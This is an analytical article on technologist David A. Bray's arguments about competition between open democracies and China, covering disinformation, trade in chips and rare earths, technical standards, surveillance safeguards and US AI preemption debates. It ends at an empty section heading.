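# David A. Bray on technology competition between open democracies and China

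## David Bray and the distinction between open and closed societies

David A. Bray is an American technologist and former senior federal official who writes and speaks about how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect competition between countries. He presents this competition as one between open societies, such as the United States and its allies, and closed ones, above all China. He believes that adversaries can exploit an open society's openness, but that it is also that society's best asset.

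Bray became chief information officer of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telecommunications, in 2013. From 2017 to the start of 2020 he was executive director of the People-Centered Internet, a coalition chaired by the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, recruited him in December 2019 to start its GeoTech Center, and he was the center's first director. He also directed the council's Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies and Data, which included two senators and two representatives, split evenly between the two parties. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, made him a distinguished fellow in 2021. He heads an advisory firm, LeadDoAdapt Ventures.

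His argument runs through these texts and appearances:

- September 15, 2020: Schmeling and Bray (2020), *Open societies must create a grand strategy framework for data*, an essay with James Schmeling, president of the National Defense University Foundation. It is the fullest statement of the position.
- 2021: the report of the Atlantic Council commission, on technology and coordination among allies.
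- 2025: an interview on deepfakes and disinformation, in Ideagen Radio's *2025 Future of Summit*.
- September 18, 2025: testimony to a congressional subcommittee, in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025).
- 2026: an article with the technologist Jeff Jonas on individuals who can do the kind of harm that once took a state, Bray and Jonas's *Democratization of Danger*.

### The terms

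Schmeling and Bray define an open society as one that values human agency, dignity and the different choices people make about work, family and how to live. Respect for free speech, privacy and intellectual work follows from those values. In a closed society, the state or a religious institution sets a single narrative, and conformity and control may rank above choice. People who actively disagree risk losing their jobs, property, contact with family or even their lives.

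The terms "open society" and "closed society" are much older than the essay. The philosopher Karl Popper, who did most to popularize them, distinguished the two by how far a society submits its own practices to organized criticism. Schmeling and Bray look at values and narrative instead, and they offer no measure of how open a given country is. They allow that some nations are not yet firmly in either camp and that the two sides compete for influence there. But they mostly use "closed" and "authoritarian" interchangeably, and the rivals they name are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

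Techno-authoritarianism is a state's use of digital technology to monitor, censor and control people, whether at home or by exporting the tools. Bray calls this "technological authoritarianism" in a statement for the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, and says countering it is essential. CNAS (2023), a Washington national security think tank, uses the term "techno-authoritarianism" for China. The most extreme case is the repression of the Uighurs in Xinjiang, but the authorities use many of the same tools across the country, and no law limits the Communist Party's power to watch citizens. The practice can also appear outside China. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, cautions that technologies are rarely authoritarian in themselves, and gives American examples, including tools to help immigration officers identify people to deport.

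In the 2020 essay, "sensemaking" means turning data into a shared understanding of what is happening, before anyone decides what to do. It is the step between data and trust, the other two words in the essay's full title. People have to know where data came from and how reliable they are, and then work out together what the data mean, before they can trust a decision based on them. An adversary can therefore paralyze a country without falsifying its data, by stopping its citizens from agreeing on what the data show.

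### How an adversary exploits openness

Schmeling and Bray grant authoritarian governments an advantage in speed. Such a government can command its military, its economy and its people, so it need not coordinate separate public and private sectors or build a consensus about where the country is heading. An open government has to do both. (They add that a state free to collect data without limits may also gain an edge in algorithms, a separate claim about AI.)

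The more serious problem is that a closed society can turn an open one's commitments against it. Free speech is the clearest case, because a debate that anyone may join is also open to a foreign intelligence service using a false name. Schmeling and Bray say that privacy and respect for intellectual work can be abused in the same way, though they explain less fully how. The attacker aims to polarize the population, divide government from business, and slow both action and reaction. Many of the people who pass on the attacker's material will not know that they are taking part.

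Open societies are more vulnerable than closed ones and cannot retaliate in kind very effectively, because a society with one enforced narrative has no open debate for outsiders to enter.

Goldsmith and Russell had already made much of this case in 2018. In *Strengths Become Vulnerabilities*, they argued that free speech, privacy, the rule of law and lightly regulated markets give authoritarian adversaries weaknesses to exploit. In the abstract published by the Hoover Institution, they disclaim any view that the costs of digitalization to the United States outweigh the benefits, but offer "reasons for pessimism". By contrast, most scholars once expected open information flows to destabilize illiberal regimes and support liberal ones, according to *The Janus Face of the Liberal International Information Order*.

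PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* reports that protests over land seizures, unpaid wages and local corruption still break out in China despite dense digital surveillance and a large network of neighborhood committees and informants, and that a protest movement formed in 2022 against the COVID-19 lockdowns. These were domestic grievances, so they do not show that a foreign power could do to China what Schmeling and Bray fear China could do to the United States. They do suggest that a closed society's control of its single narrative is a matter of degree, which the 2020 definitions leave out.

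### The two examples: COVID-19 and the 2020 election

Schmeling and Bray illustrate the threat with two events that were under way as they wrote. They say that during the pandemic, foreign military and intelligence services spread disinformation through their own networks, and Americans became divided over what was happening. This division deepened mistrust of government and health officials, which "likely hampered" containment of the virus and increased the economic damage. Adversaries then used the damage to provoke further division.

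Schmeling and Bray begin their account of the election with the complexity of its rules, which differ from state to state and county to county. Few people know these rules well, so domestic and foreign actors can mislead voters about them. Schmeling and Bray cite warnings from US intelligence agencies of interference attempts by Russia, China and others.

Six months later, the agencies published their assessment of that election, the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), which supports only part of this account. Analysts found no sign that any foreign actor had tried to alter the voting process itself, but they judged with high confidence that Russia and Iran had each run influence campaigns. The Russian campaign closely fits the mechanism the essay describes. People with links to Russian intelligence passed misleading claims about Joe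 Biden to American media organizations and officials, a troll farm used unwitting people in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria to spread its material, and Russian online actors promoted conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

China does not fit this pattern, because the analysts judged, again with high confidence, that it had considered trying to change the outcome of the presidential election and decided against it. In their view, China wanted a stable relationship with Washington, saw too little benefit in either result to risk getting caught, and expected lobbying and economic pressure to serve its purposes whoever won. The national intelligence officer for cyber issues dissented, arguing that China took some steps to undermine President Trump's reelection.

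That disagreement returned to the news in July 2026, when the Trump administration declassified further records. They show sharp disputes inside the agencies over how to assess and report China's activity, according to IANS's *US spy agencies split over China election intel* (2026). They also give new detail on how Chinese intelligence collected information about American voters. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump stretches declassified China intelligence into broader 2020 election claims*, concluded that the records do not weaken the earlier findings, and Frontado (2026), in *Many allegations, little evidence*, found no support in them for Trump's claim that Beijing hacked the election. Collecting voter data is espionage, which may be preparation for manipulation but is a different act from the one Schmeling and Bray describe.

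The examples establish that hostile states exploit open debate, but not how much harm this does. The 2021 assessment did not address how foreign influence affected the result. The essay calls it "likely" that disinformation increased mistrust and that mistrust made the pandemic worse, but gives no evidence for either link. The examples are also stronger evidence against Moscow than against Beijing.

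### Plurality, polarization and secrecy

Schmeling and Bray call plurality, or encouraging different perspectives, an open society's "distinguishing advantage," and they want the United States to commit to it more strongly rather than become less open. They argue that different views have driven innovation and that a government that cannot simply command its people can still draw on the strengths of all of them. Captain Daryk Zirkle, a naval officer whose comment appears alongside the essay, puts it more bluntly: "Open societies argue about it endlessly, but that's the point."

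They offer no evidence for the link to innovation, and China is a difficult case for that claim. In Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Rise of Smart Authoritarianism in China*, a scholar of great powers recalls initially thinking that technological leadership was the one attribute of a great power China seemed to lack. China's technological rise since then makes it hard to argue that innovation requires plurality, though plurality may still help.

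Plurality is also supposed to help a society find its mistakes, since critical thinking and wider exposure to data and methods let more people test an analysis. The essay's main example of a mistake complicates this, because the correction came from better secret intelligence and owed little to open argument. In the 1950s American analysts greatly overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet, and the United States spent heavily in response. The government eventually discovered the error from U-2 spy plane photographs, which it kept from the public.

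Schmeling and Bray use the episode to make a point about trust, then turn to domestic causes. They accept that secrecy protects sources and lives, but it also leaves citizens unable to check what officials tell them, and foreign actors can exploit that doubt. During the 2020 campaign, the agencies announced conclusions about interference while withholding much of the evidence, and politicians endorsed or dismissed those conclusions as it suited them. The essay proposes doing data work "with people" instead of to them, and suggests letting technology experts from private companies serve as reservists. Schmeling and Bray also describe polarization as an existing condition across the open societies, from Europe to New Zealand, that foreign powers aggravate.

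This part of the argument has held up well. *From Panic to Policy* (2024), a review of research on foreign propaganda, links the perceived success of interference to existing conditions in the target population, including doubt about its institutions and leaders. If that is right, a government does more by repairing trust at home than by responding to each foreign falsehood. Some evidence also supports disclosure. The National Intelligence Council judged that public awareness probably helped counter influence operations in 2020, and that exposing the Russian and Iranian efforts probably made them harder to deny.

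### The 2025 talk on deepfakes

In his 2025 interview with Ideagen Radio, Bray still described an asymmetry between open and closed societies, but he changed much of the argument around it. When the interviewer suggested that free countries are at a disadvantage because some others are not free, Bray answered "100%." His reason was narrower than in 2020. Free societies do not police what people think, and if they begin to take down content and enforce one version of events, they are on a "slippery slope to autocracy". An open society that adopted this defense, which works for closed societies, would become closed itself.

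Generative AI is the new element, and Bray said it can fake a person's voice from about 43 seconds of recorded speech. He had just returned from a NATO exercise in Copenhagen in which the imaginary adversary spent the first 12 to 16 hours only spreading a story. It claimed that it was the victim and the United States was the aggressor, and videos showed world leaders plotting together. Communications failed and cyberattacks began only after that.

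An attacker no longer has to be a state. Bray compares the capabilities a smartphone gives its owner to roughly those of the CIA or the KGB in the early 1980s, and the targets now include companies whose executives never expected to deal with foreign intelligence services. His longest example does not involve a closed society. In 2017, by his account, the FCC received 7,000 to 8,000 comments a minute in the early morning during a public proceeding. The agency's lawyers would not let him block bots, because a screening test might shut out people who could not see or hear, and hidden detection would look like surveillance. Bray said that New York's attorney general later found that at least 18 million of the 23 million comments were manufactured, in equal numbers from each political side. The rules that kept the process open had left it exposed to manipulation by Americans. The episode is contested.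 In 2018 the FCC's inspector general rejected the agency's original explanation that the comment site had been deliberately attacked, and attributed the disruption largely to viewers of a television comedy program and to flaws in the system's design.

Bray's proposed remedy has changed the most. In 2020, Schmeling and Bray called for a national grand strategy involving government, the military, companies, allies and the public, with trade ties that would leave open and closed societies dependent on each other. In 2025, Bray mainly emphasized verification by individuals and private groups. People and companies would vouch for their own recordings with a stamp, which a coalition or a firm might run, though he preferred that the large platforms not run it. He advised people to "assume it's bunk" when something has no such stamp, until several sources confirm it.

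That advice is in tension with the aim of shared sensemaking, because a public that disbelieves everything by default is hard to inform in an emergency as well as hard to fool. According to a commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point, fear of manipulation can damage a society more than the manipulation does. Bray recognizes that ordinary people have far too little time to check information thoroughly. He noted that the CIA has more than 15,000 analysts who may take three or four weeks over a question and are still sometimes wrong. He expects many people to pay a service to do the checking, and he supports the work of Ellen McCarthy, a former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, on tools for judging the quality of information. It is uncertain whether enough people want such tools. In The Cipher Brief's *Fighting Disinformation in the AI Era*, McCarthy said that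 media organizations regularly question the demand, and that she runs her Trust in Media Cooperative partly to prove that it exists.

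## The 2020 strategy proposal: trade with China and coordination among allies

In 2020, Schmeling and Bray proposed a grand strategy that starts from trade. They distinguish four possible relations between an open and a closed society, depending on whether each needs the other.

| Relation | Does the closed society depend on the open one? | Does the open society depend on the closed one? |
|---|---|---|
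| Open society dependent | No | Yes |
| Mutual entanglement | Yes | Yes |
| Decoupled | No | No |
| Closed society dependent | Yes | No |

Short of the closed society becoming open, they say, winning means getting it to pursue the same relation that the open society wants.

### The argument for mutual entanglement

Schmeling and Bray doubt that an open society can afford to need nothing from a closed society that depends on it, although that arrangement looks desirable at first. The open society would have to find other partners to supply the resources, labor and services it now buys from the closed society, and there may not be enough of them if the closed society's economy is very large. Otherwise it would have to do the work at home, which they expect would shrink its economy and lower pay. Workers would protest and perhaps riot, and companies would move elsewhere.

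A closed society faces similar costs but can suppress the reaction. It can hold down wages, put down protests, stop companies from leaving and direct its industry to make what it used to import. It can therefore realistically try to make the open society dependent while escaping dependence itself. An open society that can neither do the same nor decouple completely has one tolerable option left, which is mutual entanglement. Trade disputes would continue, but each side would depend too much on the other to let them go too far. The open society would need trustworthy data on both economies to see how entangled they are, which is why the strategy for data includes a theory of trade.

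The claim about wages is the weakest. Low wages leave households with less to spend, so factories need foreign buyers for what their own workers cannot afford. A closed society that insulated itself this way would need fewer imports but more export markets. Repression also has limits, as the continuing protests in China over unpaid wages suggest. The claim about industry is more plausible, because a government that can order its companies to give up a better foreign product can bear the replacement cost for longer.

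### The version for global governance

Schmeling and Bray apply the same four relations to international institutions such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization, but consider influence instead of dependence. An open society holds a closed one "in check" when institutions that favor open norms influence the closed society and institutions that favor closed norms do not influence the open one.

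This option also looks ideal but has drawbacks. An open society that shuts out a closed society's influence must close itself off from at least that country, which makes it less open. Doing so also gives the other government an excuse to seal off its population and a motive to found rival institutions. Neaher, Bray and colleagues (2021), in *Standardizing the Future*, cite the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a rival that China founded because it felt it had no adequate place in existing institutions.

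So the realistic aim is again mutual entanglement, but here the open society has an advantage because it should find allies more easily. Schmeling and Bray think a closed society can recruit only countries that share its preference for control or depend on it. An open society wastes this advantage if it acts alone, since its rival can then portray it as a bully. They advise recruiting allies through shared values and interdependence, because allies who are merely dependent may become resentful.

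Economic dependence may win China more supporters than the 2020 proposal assumes. Neaher and colleagues count 128 countries as more economically dependent on China than on the United States. They add that in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that allocates communications frequencies, China relies on support from the countries that benefit most from its investment.

The essay's section on information environments repeats the governance text almost word for word instead of analyzing the subject. Remarks elsewhere give only the conclusions that an open society loses some of its openness if it walls off its information, that a closed society can do this more easily, and that mutual entanglement is again the feasible goal. The essay most needs to give its reasoning here because disinformation is its main example of the threat. It is also unclear what entanglement would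 mean between an open debate and a censored one.

### Chips and rare earths

Trade between the United States and China in two goods illustrates the table. For advanced AI chips, the closed society is dependent, because Chinese developers want processors that the American company Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures in Taiwan.

The United States introduced export controls on these chips in 2022 and later tightened them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It eased them in January 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia. Officials began to consider export applications for one powerful chip, the H200, case by case, and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment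 to the mainland, though several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, but on November 17 it announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them.

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced chip can still rent time on one abroad. To restrict this access, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses on November 16 for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

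Beijing's refusal supports one of the essay's premises. The Chinese government denied its own companies a product they wanted, even though they were short of computing power, in order to escape dependence. The refusal also weakens the idea that a country can control a rival that depends on it.

The open society depends on China for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In 2021 the United States imported 80 percent of its supply directly from China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Report of the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies* (2021), produced by the commission that Bray directed. China imposed export controls on certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded them that October. It paused the expansion for a year after a Trump–Xi summit, and on November 9, 2026 it extended the pause only until January 10, 2027, according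 to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

In 2024, China separately banned the sale to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It has suspended that ban until January 27, 2027, according to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Before the latest extensions, AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that a return of Chinese controls could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets.

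The entanglement is mutual only when the two goods are considered together. Each country depends on the other for one of them, so each government can hurt the other and has a reason to hold back. The truce partly fits the essay's prediction of conflict that continues within limits. But China's pauses have shrunk from a year to two months, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the leaders' meeting on November 19 left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The restraint may also be unequal. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) judged that Trump had gained little from three summits that year while Xi's position had improved.

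### What keeps entanglement stable?

Schmeling and Bray do not explain why a closed society that would rather have a dependent partner should settle for mutual dependence. They call for incentives and norms that would persuade it, but name none. Each side is tempted to reduce its own dependence while the other stays dependent. If both reduce it, they decouple. If only the closed society can bear the cost, as the essay assumes, the open society ends up dependent. On the essay's premises, entanglement therefore tends to break down unless insulation becomes too expensive for the closed society as well.

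Fear of retaliation can slow this, as it seems to have done with chips and rare earths. But the American threat to withhold chips weakens as advanced chip plants open in China, and so does the Chinese threat to withhold rare earths as new mines open elsewhere.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that such threats arise because much of the traffic in global networks for money, data and goods runs through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to use that authority, can monitor what passes through (the panopticon effect) and shut a rival out (the chokepoint effect). Their best-known case is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. American officials used its records to trace terrorist financing, and later pressed successfully for it to cut off Iranian banks.

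This is a problem for the table, which records whether each side depends on the other but not how heavily, or how quickly it could find a substitute. Two countries can depend on each other very unequally. American imports of rare earths are worth very little compared with the chips Nvidia sold to China in a single quarter, but they give Beijing a great deal of leverage because mines and processing plants take years to build.

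The case for decoupling follows from this. If a rival can use a dependence as a threat, more entanglement gives it more to threaten with, and the threat is greatest in a war, when trade might stop anyway. China has kept its ban on selling dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users throughout the truce, so entanglement has not protected the supplies that would matter most in a conflict. The essay's objection, that the closed economy may be too large to replace, applies to complete decoupling. A government could instead stop depending on a rival for a short list of critical goods and keep trading in the rest. Lower pay and a smaller economy are much weaker objections to this partial decoupling.

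Coordination among allies is the best defense of the essay's position, though Schmeling and Bray develop the point more for governance than for trade. A closed society can withstand the loss of one customer more easily than the loss of a whole bloc. If open societies act together, it loses more by insulating itself, which gives it a reason to stay entangled that the essay otherwise doesn't provide. Open societies can also replace critical supplies more cheaply together than alone. The Atlantic Council commission named South Africa, Canada, Australia, Brazil, India, Malaysia and Malawi as countries with rare earths, and suggested that cooperative agreements could increase American supplies.

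The defense works only if the allies cooperate, and the American chip rule of November 2026 could make that harder. Brazil and Malaysia, both on the commission's list of countries with rare earths, are among the five that Washington said pose an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The rule may well be necessary to stop Chinese developers from renting chips in those countries, but it burdens countries whose help the United States would need to escape a Chinese monopoly, and it makes the charge of bullying easier to believe.

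### The 2021 commission

In May 2021, the Atlantic Council commission turned the general advice about allies into specific proposals. Accenture Federal Services and Amazon Web Services, which both sell technology services to the US government, supported the work, according to the Atlantic Council. The commission wanted a new multilateral mechanism for like-minded democracies to coordinate technology policy, standards and development, and to share data and research results. The United States would also review each year how other countries use technology, with attention to privacy and human rights, and choose its partners partly on that basis. It would assess critical supply chains jointly with allies and take a more active part in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body it had helped found. The proposed "Global GeoTech Alliance" would have been an advisory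 group of American officials and company representatives, not a pact between countries.

On supply chains, the commission moved away from the 2020 essay. It said that new materials and manufacturing methods could let the United States eliminate critical dependences on foreign sources, and it favored larger stockpiles, more domestic chip production and faster permits for mines. Permits took about ten years, when two or three might be possible. The commission even counted reliance on chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea as a fundamental risk, although both are American partners. Decoupling in selected goods is compatible with entanglement in trade as a whole, but neither text gives a rule for choosing which goods to decouple.

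The supply-chain proposals made the most progress, partly because the government had already started on them. Before the commission reported, Congress had authorized incentives for domestic chip production, the Defense Department was funding rare earth projects, and President Biden had ordered a review of critical supply chains. Congress then provided about $52 billion for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The commission may have caused little of this. Two of its honorary co-chairs, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Michael McCaul, had helped introduce the original chip legislation in 2020.

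Coordination among allies advanced less. In *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance*, Jain and Kroenig (2022) noted that the G7, the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) had all begun to cooperate on technology. They considered these efforts valuable but thought they covered too few countries and technologies, and they found no integrated framework among the leading democracies. Members of their proposed alliance would first agree on rules among themselves, then negotiate with autocracies from a position of strength. Schmeling and Bray had advised something similar, though Jain and Kroenig put more weight on winning a technological race.

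### Technical standards

Standards are shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together, and a company whose technology becomes the standard can earn large licensing fees. In 2020 China released China Standards 2035, a fifteen-year plan to increase its role in setting standards. Many American policymakers feared that China would fill the standards bodies with loyal delegates. Neaher and colleagues tested that fear by counting votes in 39 international bodies as of July 2021. They published their report in partnership with the American Edge Project, a coalition that promotes American technology companies.

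They found that the United States held at least half the votes in eleven of them. None of the other eight countries studied, including China, held half in any. China had a larger share of the votes than the United States in 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks (19 percent compared with 13 percent). It also supplied 28 percent of the rapporteurs, who lead work on particular questions, in the study groups of the ITU's telecommunication standards arm, while the United States supplied 4 percent. China was far from dominating the system, but it was strongest in telecommunications, the field that worried Washington most.

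The count assigns a company's vote to the country of its headquarters, so it does not measure whether a government directs that vote. Some of the law enforcement experts the team interviewed suspected that seemingly independent businesses were acting for Beijing. The figures also cover only one year, so they cannot show how fast China's share is growing.

Neaher and colleagues argue that a standard's quality matters more than votes, because companies and countries adopt most standards voluntarily. France spent years promoting its color television system, SECAM, and persuaded several countries to adopt it. Most of Europe still chose the West German system, PAL, which was easier to edit and worked better with other equipment. The example is less reassuring about China, because its home market is far larger than France's was, and Neaher and colleagues concede that a large market can reduce the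 disadvantages of using a separate standard.

The report describes three futures that roughly match the essay's relations for governance. In one, the United States accepts China as a peer and seeks a balance of interests, which is close to mutual entanglement. In another, coalitions press China to follow common rules in return for influence. In the worst, an attempt to exclude China meets resistance from European governments and ends with two blocs and incompatible technology.

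Neaher and colleagues advise Washington to invest in technology good enough for others to adopt, rather than push China out of the standards bodies or pack them with Americans. Experts they interviewed proposed a strategic technology office to link government and industry, steadier participation by existing delegates, and more money for open-source standards and for the American National Standards Institute. The Biden administration's national standards strategy of May 2023 was similar, with investment and participation among its main objectives and the private sector still in the lead. The overlap does not show that the report influenced the strategy, since American standards policy had long relied on private companies.

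## Governing data and AI without persistent surveillance

Schmeling and Bray want the United States to use data better than its rivals without continuously watching its own people. They say security agencies should do data work with people, not to them, both for moral reasons and for the practical reason that people may distrust a process "simply for a lack of involvement".

The essay mostly describes participation as understanding how analysts turn data into conclusions and how to judge whom to trust. It does not propose opening intelligence files. Publishing everything the government knows about China's navy, for example, would make that navy's weapons harder to counter, so participation has to mean less than full access.

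The strategy has three requirements:

- **Open development.** The government and its partners would develop goals and techniques transparently, and would set standards for ethical data practices.
- **Tools for participation.** New technologies would let the public take part in collecting and sharing data and in the decisions that follow. Independent mechanisms would check that this work does not become persistent surveillance, whether open or hidden.
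- **Education and shared power.** The public, companies and officials would learn the benefits and risks. Many groups would take part, because a few powerful actors might "slip into persistent surveillance, total control, or singular narratives".

### Where participation becomes surveillance

These requirements seem to conflict with the idea they serve. Schmeling and Bray want open societies to define themselves less by geography and more by "intentional cues, behaviors, and attestations", like a global network. An attestation is a statement that someone vouches for, like the stamp Bray later suggested for genuine recordings. The essay does not define the other terms or give examples. Behavior can define a society only if somebody records it, and Schmeling and Bray call for "instrumenting actions over time", which appears to mean measuring and logging what people do.

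The word "intentional" best distinguishes the network from surveillance. Someone who signs a document or joins a health study means to send a signal, unlike someone followed down the street by a camera. On this reading, the network would record only what people choose to disclose.

The choice to send the signals means little if people need to send them to be trusted, because anyone who declines becomes an outsider. Voluntary records can also reveal a lot when someone combines several years of them. Limits on how long anyone may keep the records, who may combine them and for what purpose would therefore matter at least as much as the original consent.

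The essay sets no such limits. It names no statute, no body to carry out the independent checks and no remedy for people the system harms. The checks would verify that operators apply ethical processes consistently, but an agency can also apply a permissive rule consistently. A strategy essay can reasonably leave legal drafting to others, but the missing details are most of what would distinguish this proposal from the monitoring it rejects.

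### The "smoke detector" proposals

Bray and Jonas supplied some of those details in 2026. They want cities to study and test networks of sensors that could detect drone rotors, chemical releases or pathogens. Their model is the household smoke detector, which reacts to smoke but records nothing about the people in the house. Each sensor would analyze data on the device and send only an alert.

Bray and Jonas also list safeguards that the 2020 essay lacked. Communities would have to consent through local democratic processes, and programs would expire unless reauthorized. Operators would collect as little data as possible under independent oversight, and people would have a right to know if a system had flagged them and to seek redress. They still do not say which law would create these rights or who would enforce them.

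The smoke detector comparison works best for pathogens. Wastewater can show that a virus is circulating in a city without identifying anyone who carries it. In *Biological Smoke Detectors*, published in June 2026, Bray answered the charge that such monitoring would create a surveillance state. He suggested starting with one willing community, where a citizen group might oversee every decision.

The comparison is a poor fit for the other main proposal, matching records held by different organizations. Bray and Jonas imagine an unknown buyer who gets a large quantity of a hazardous ingredient from a chemical supplier and also rents a truck. Neither event is suspicious alone. Software would let police, health agencies and private security firms discover that they hold related records, without revealing the underlying data unless there was a match.

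This avoids a central database, but the software must still screen many innocent people's transactions to single someone out. A farmer who buys fertilizer and rents a truck might fit the same pattern, so much depends on the threshold for an alert. Bray and Jonas acknowledge this and warn of "scope creep" between the design and its use, but they do not say who should set the threshold. They would automatically delete data that fall below it, which protects privacy but could also erase the evidence an overseer needs to find out how often the system has searched innocent people.

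Bray opposes restricting AI, which means a society that follows his advice has to rely more on detecting misuse. He argues in *Biological Smoke Detectors* that limiting AI systems' access to biological data would not stop malicious actors, who would build their own models outside any regulator's reach. He cites WormGPT, a language model made for cybercrime. He adds that knowing how to make a weapon is different from having the skill, equipment and materials to do it. These are good reasons to doubt that restrictions would stop everyone, but restrictions might still stop or delay some people.

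### The 2025 testimony

Bray came closer to naming legal limits on September 18, 2025, when he testified at a hearing on whether Congress should override state AI laws. According to the House Judiciary Committee's record, he recommended that policy advance freedom, human agency and individual liberties, and that Congress update laws for particular fields instead of passing sweeping new AI rules. He also recommended that Congress look for places where "light touch" policy is needed to protect those liberties.

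Bray proposed updating the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies' records about individuals, and HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy. He did not tell the subcommittee what to change in either. On protecting liberties, he cited the "right to be left alone" associated with Justice Louis Brandeis. He said people should be able to choose whether an AI system uses their data and whether it processes the data locally or in the cloud. He described this as a right of "law abiding citizens", a troublesome qualification when a monitoring system is meant to find out who is breaking the law.

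He also promoted federated learning, which trains a model on data where they are stored, so the owner does not have to hand them over. A musician, for instance, could let a model learn from recordings in return for payment. The method reduces copying, but it does not limit what the finished model can be used for. Several police departments, for example, could use it to train a facial recognition system together.

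Bray mentioned China in one sentence of his oral testimony, saying that the United States faces competition from the Chinese Communist Party over AI's future, including through its AI Plus initiative, a program to spread AI across the Chinese economy. He spoke of "free societies and free markets" but did not repeat the 2020 argument about open and closed societies.

Others at the hearing put more emphasis on China. The subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, said that America innovates, China duplicates and Europe regulates, and used the rivalry to argue against a patchwork of state laws. Jamie Raskin, the full committee's senior Democrat, answered that it would be dangerous to think the country must become more like China to compete with it. His argument is close to Schmeling and Bray's view that an open society should compete by staying open, but he used it to defend regulation.

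### State laws and federal preemption

Bray said that lawmakers should address harmful applications of AI without limiting innovation in the underlying technology. He did not tell the subcommittee whether Congress should preempt state AI laws (displace them with federal law). When Issa asked whether people harmed by AI must be able to sue under state law if federal law gives them no grounds, Bray agreed.

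Neil Richards, a privacy scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, sat on the same panel and opposed broad preemption. Richards (2025), in *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, called it reckless because AI will certainly cause harms, not all of which are known yet. States had already required companies to publish privacy policies and report data breaches, and had restricted facial recognition without consent. In his view, these laws helped the technology industry because people were more willing to use services they could trust.

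Richards also told the subcommittee that the right to be left alone had developed through common law, which judges build up case by case. This matters for Bray's proposal because a choice about personal data protects people only if they can enforce it. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so state legislatures and courts have set many of the enforceable limits.

Bray and Richards both wanted to keep remedies for people harmed by AI. Issa asked Richards whether preserving common law and existing grounds for lawsuits would be enough. Richards replied that states should also remain free to experiment with new laws. Richards has the better case on surveillance, because updating the Privacy Act and HIPAA would still leave many private companies covered by neither.

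His case is weaker for rules on how companies build and test the largest models. Representative Ted Lieu asked how a company could comply if 17 states set different testing requirements for the same model. Richards conceded that it would be "very challenging" and said he would welcome a reasonable federal AI statute. The other two witnesses, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, wanted the federal government to control the development of such models but would leave states some power over how people use AI.

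The dispute remains unresolved. A few months before the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A bipartisan draft bill would preempt them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). As of late October 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, and Colorado's law was being contested in court (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

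### A shift toward companies and personal devices

After the hearing, Bray turned to the conduct of American companies. In OODA Loop's *Our AI Industry Must Do Better*, he warned that the United States must not let AI create "surveillance economies". He wants people and organizations to be able to run AI on their own machines, and he objects to operating systems or devices that force them to share data. He says it is "ultimately on" AI companies to make this happen, but that the law may compel them if they do not. In OODA Loop's *AI and Bio Tech: A Conversation with Dr. David Bray*, he said that companies' design choices will shape freedom at least as much as government policy will.

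Bray expects customers to reward companies that offer this control. But he also says the internet degraded once advertising began to drive everything, and that happened while customers were supposedly free to go elsewhere. A company that profits from personal data has a reason to make refusal difficult, so individual choice probably needs legal support.

Constellation Research's *What Happens When AI and Geopolitics Become Inseparable?* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 program on which Bray again recommended decentralization. He favors open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and AI that runs on personal devices, partly because communities could then choose their own filters. On the same program, the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull warned that someone could manipulate AI filters for illiberal ends inside a democracy.

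Bray's aims have changed little since 2020. He still wants to protect human agency and privacy and to prevent a few actors from gaining too much power. How he proposes to do this has changed more, as it did for disinformation. Defense institutions were to develop the 2020 framework, while his recent work relies more on devices that people control, on local communities and on companies. It also treats companies more clearly as a possible source of surveillance.

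### Surveillance by democracies

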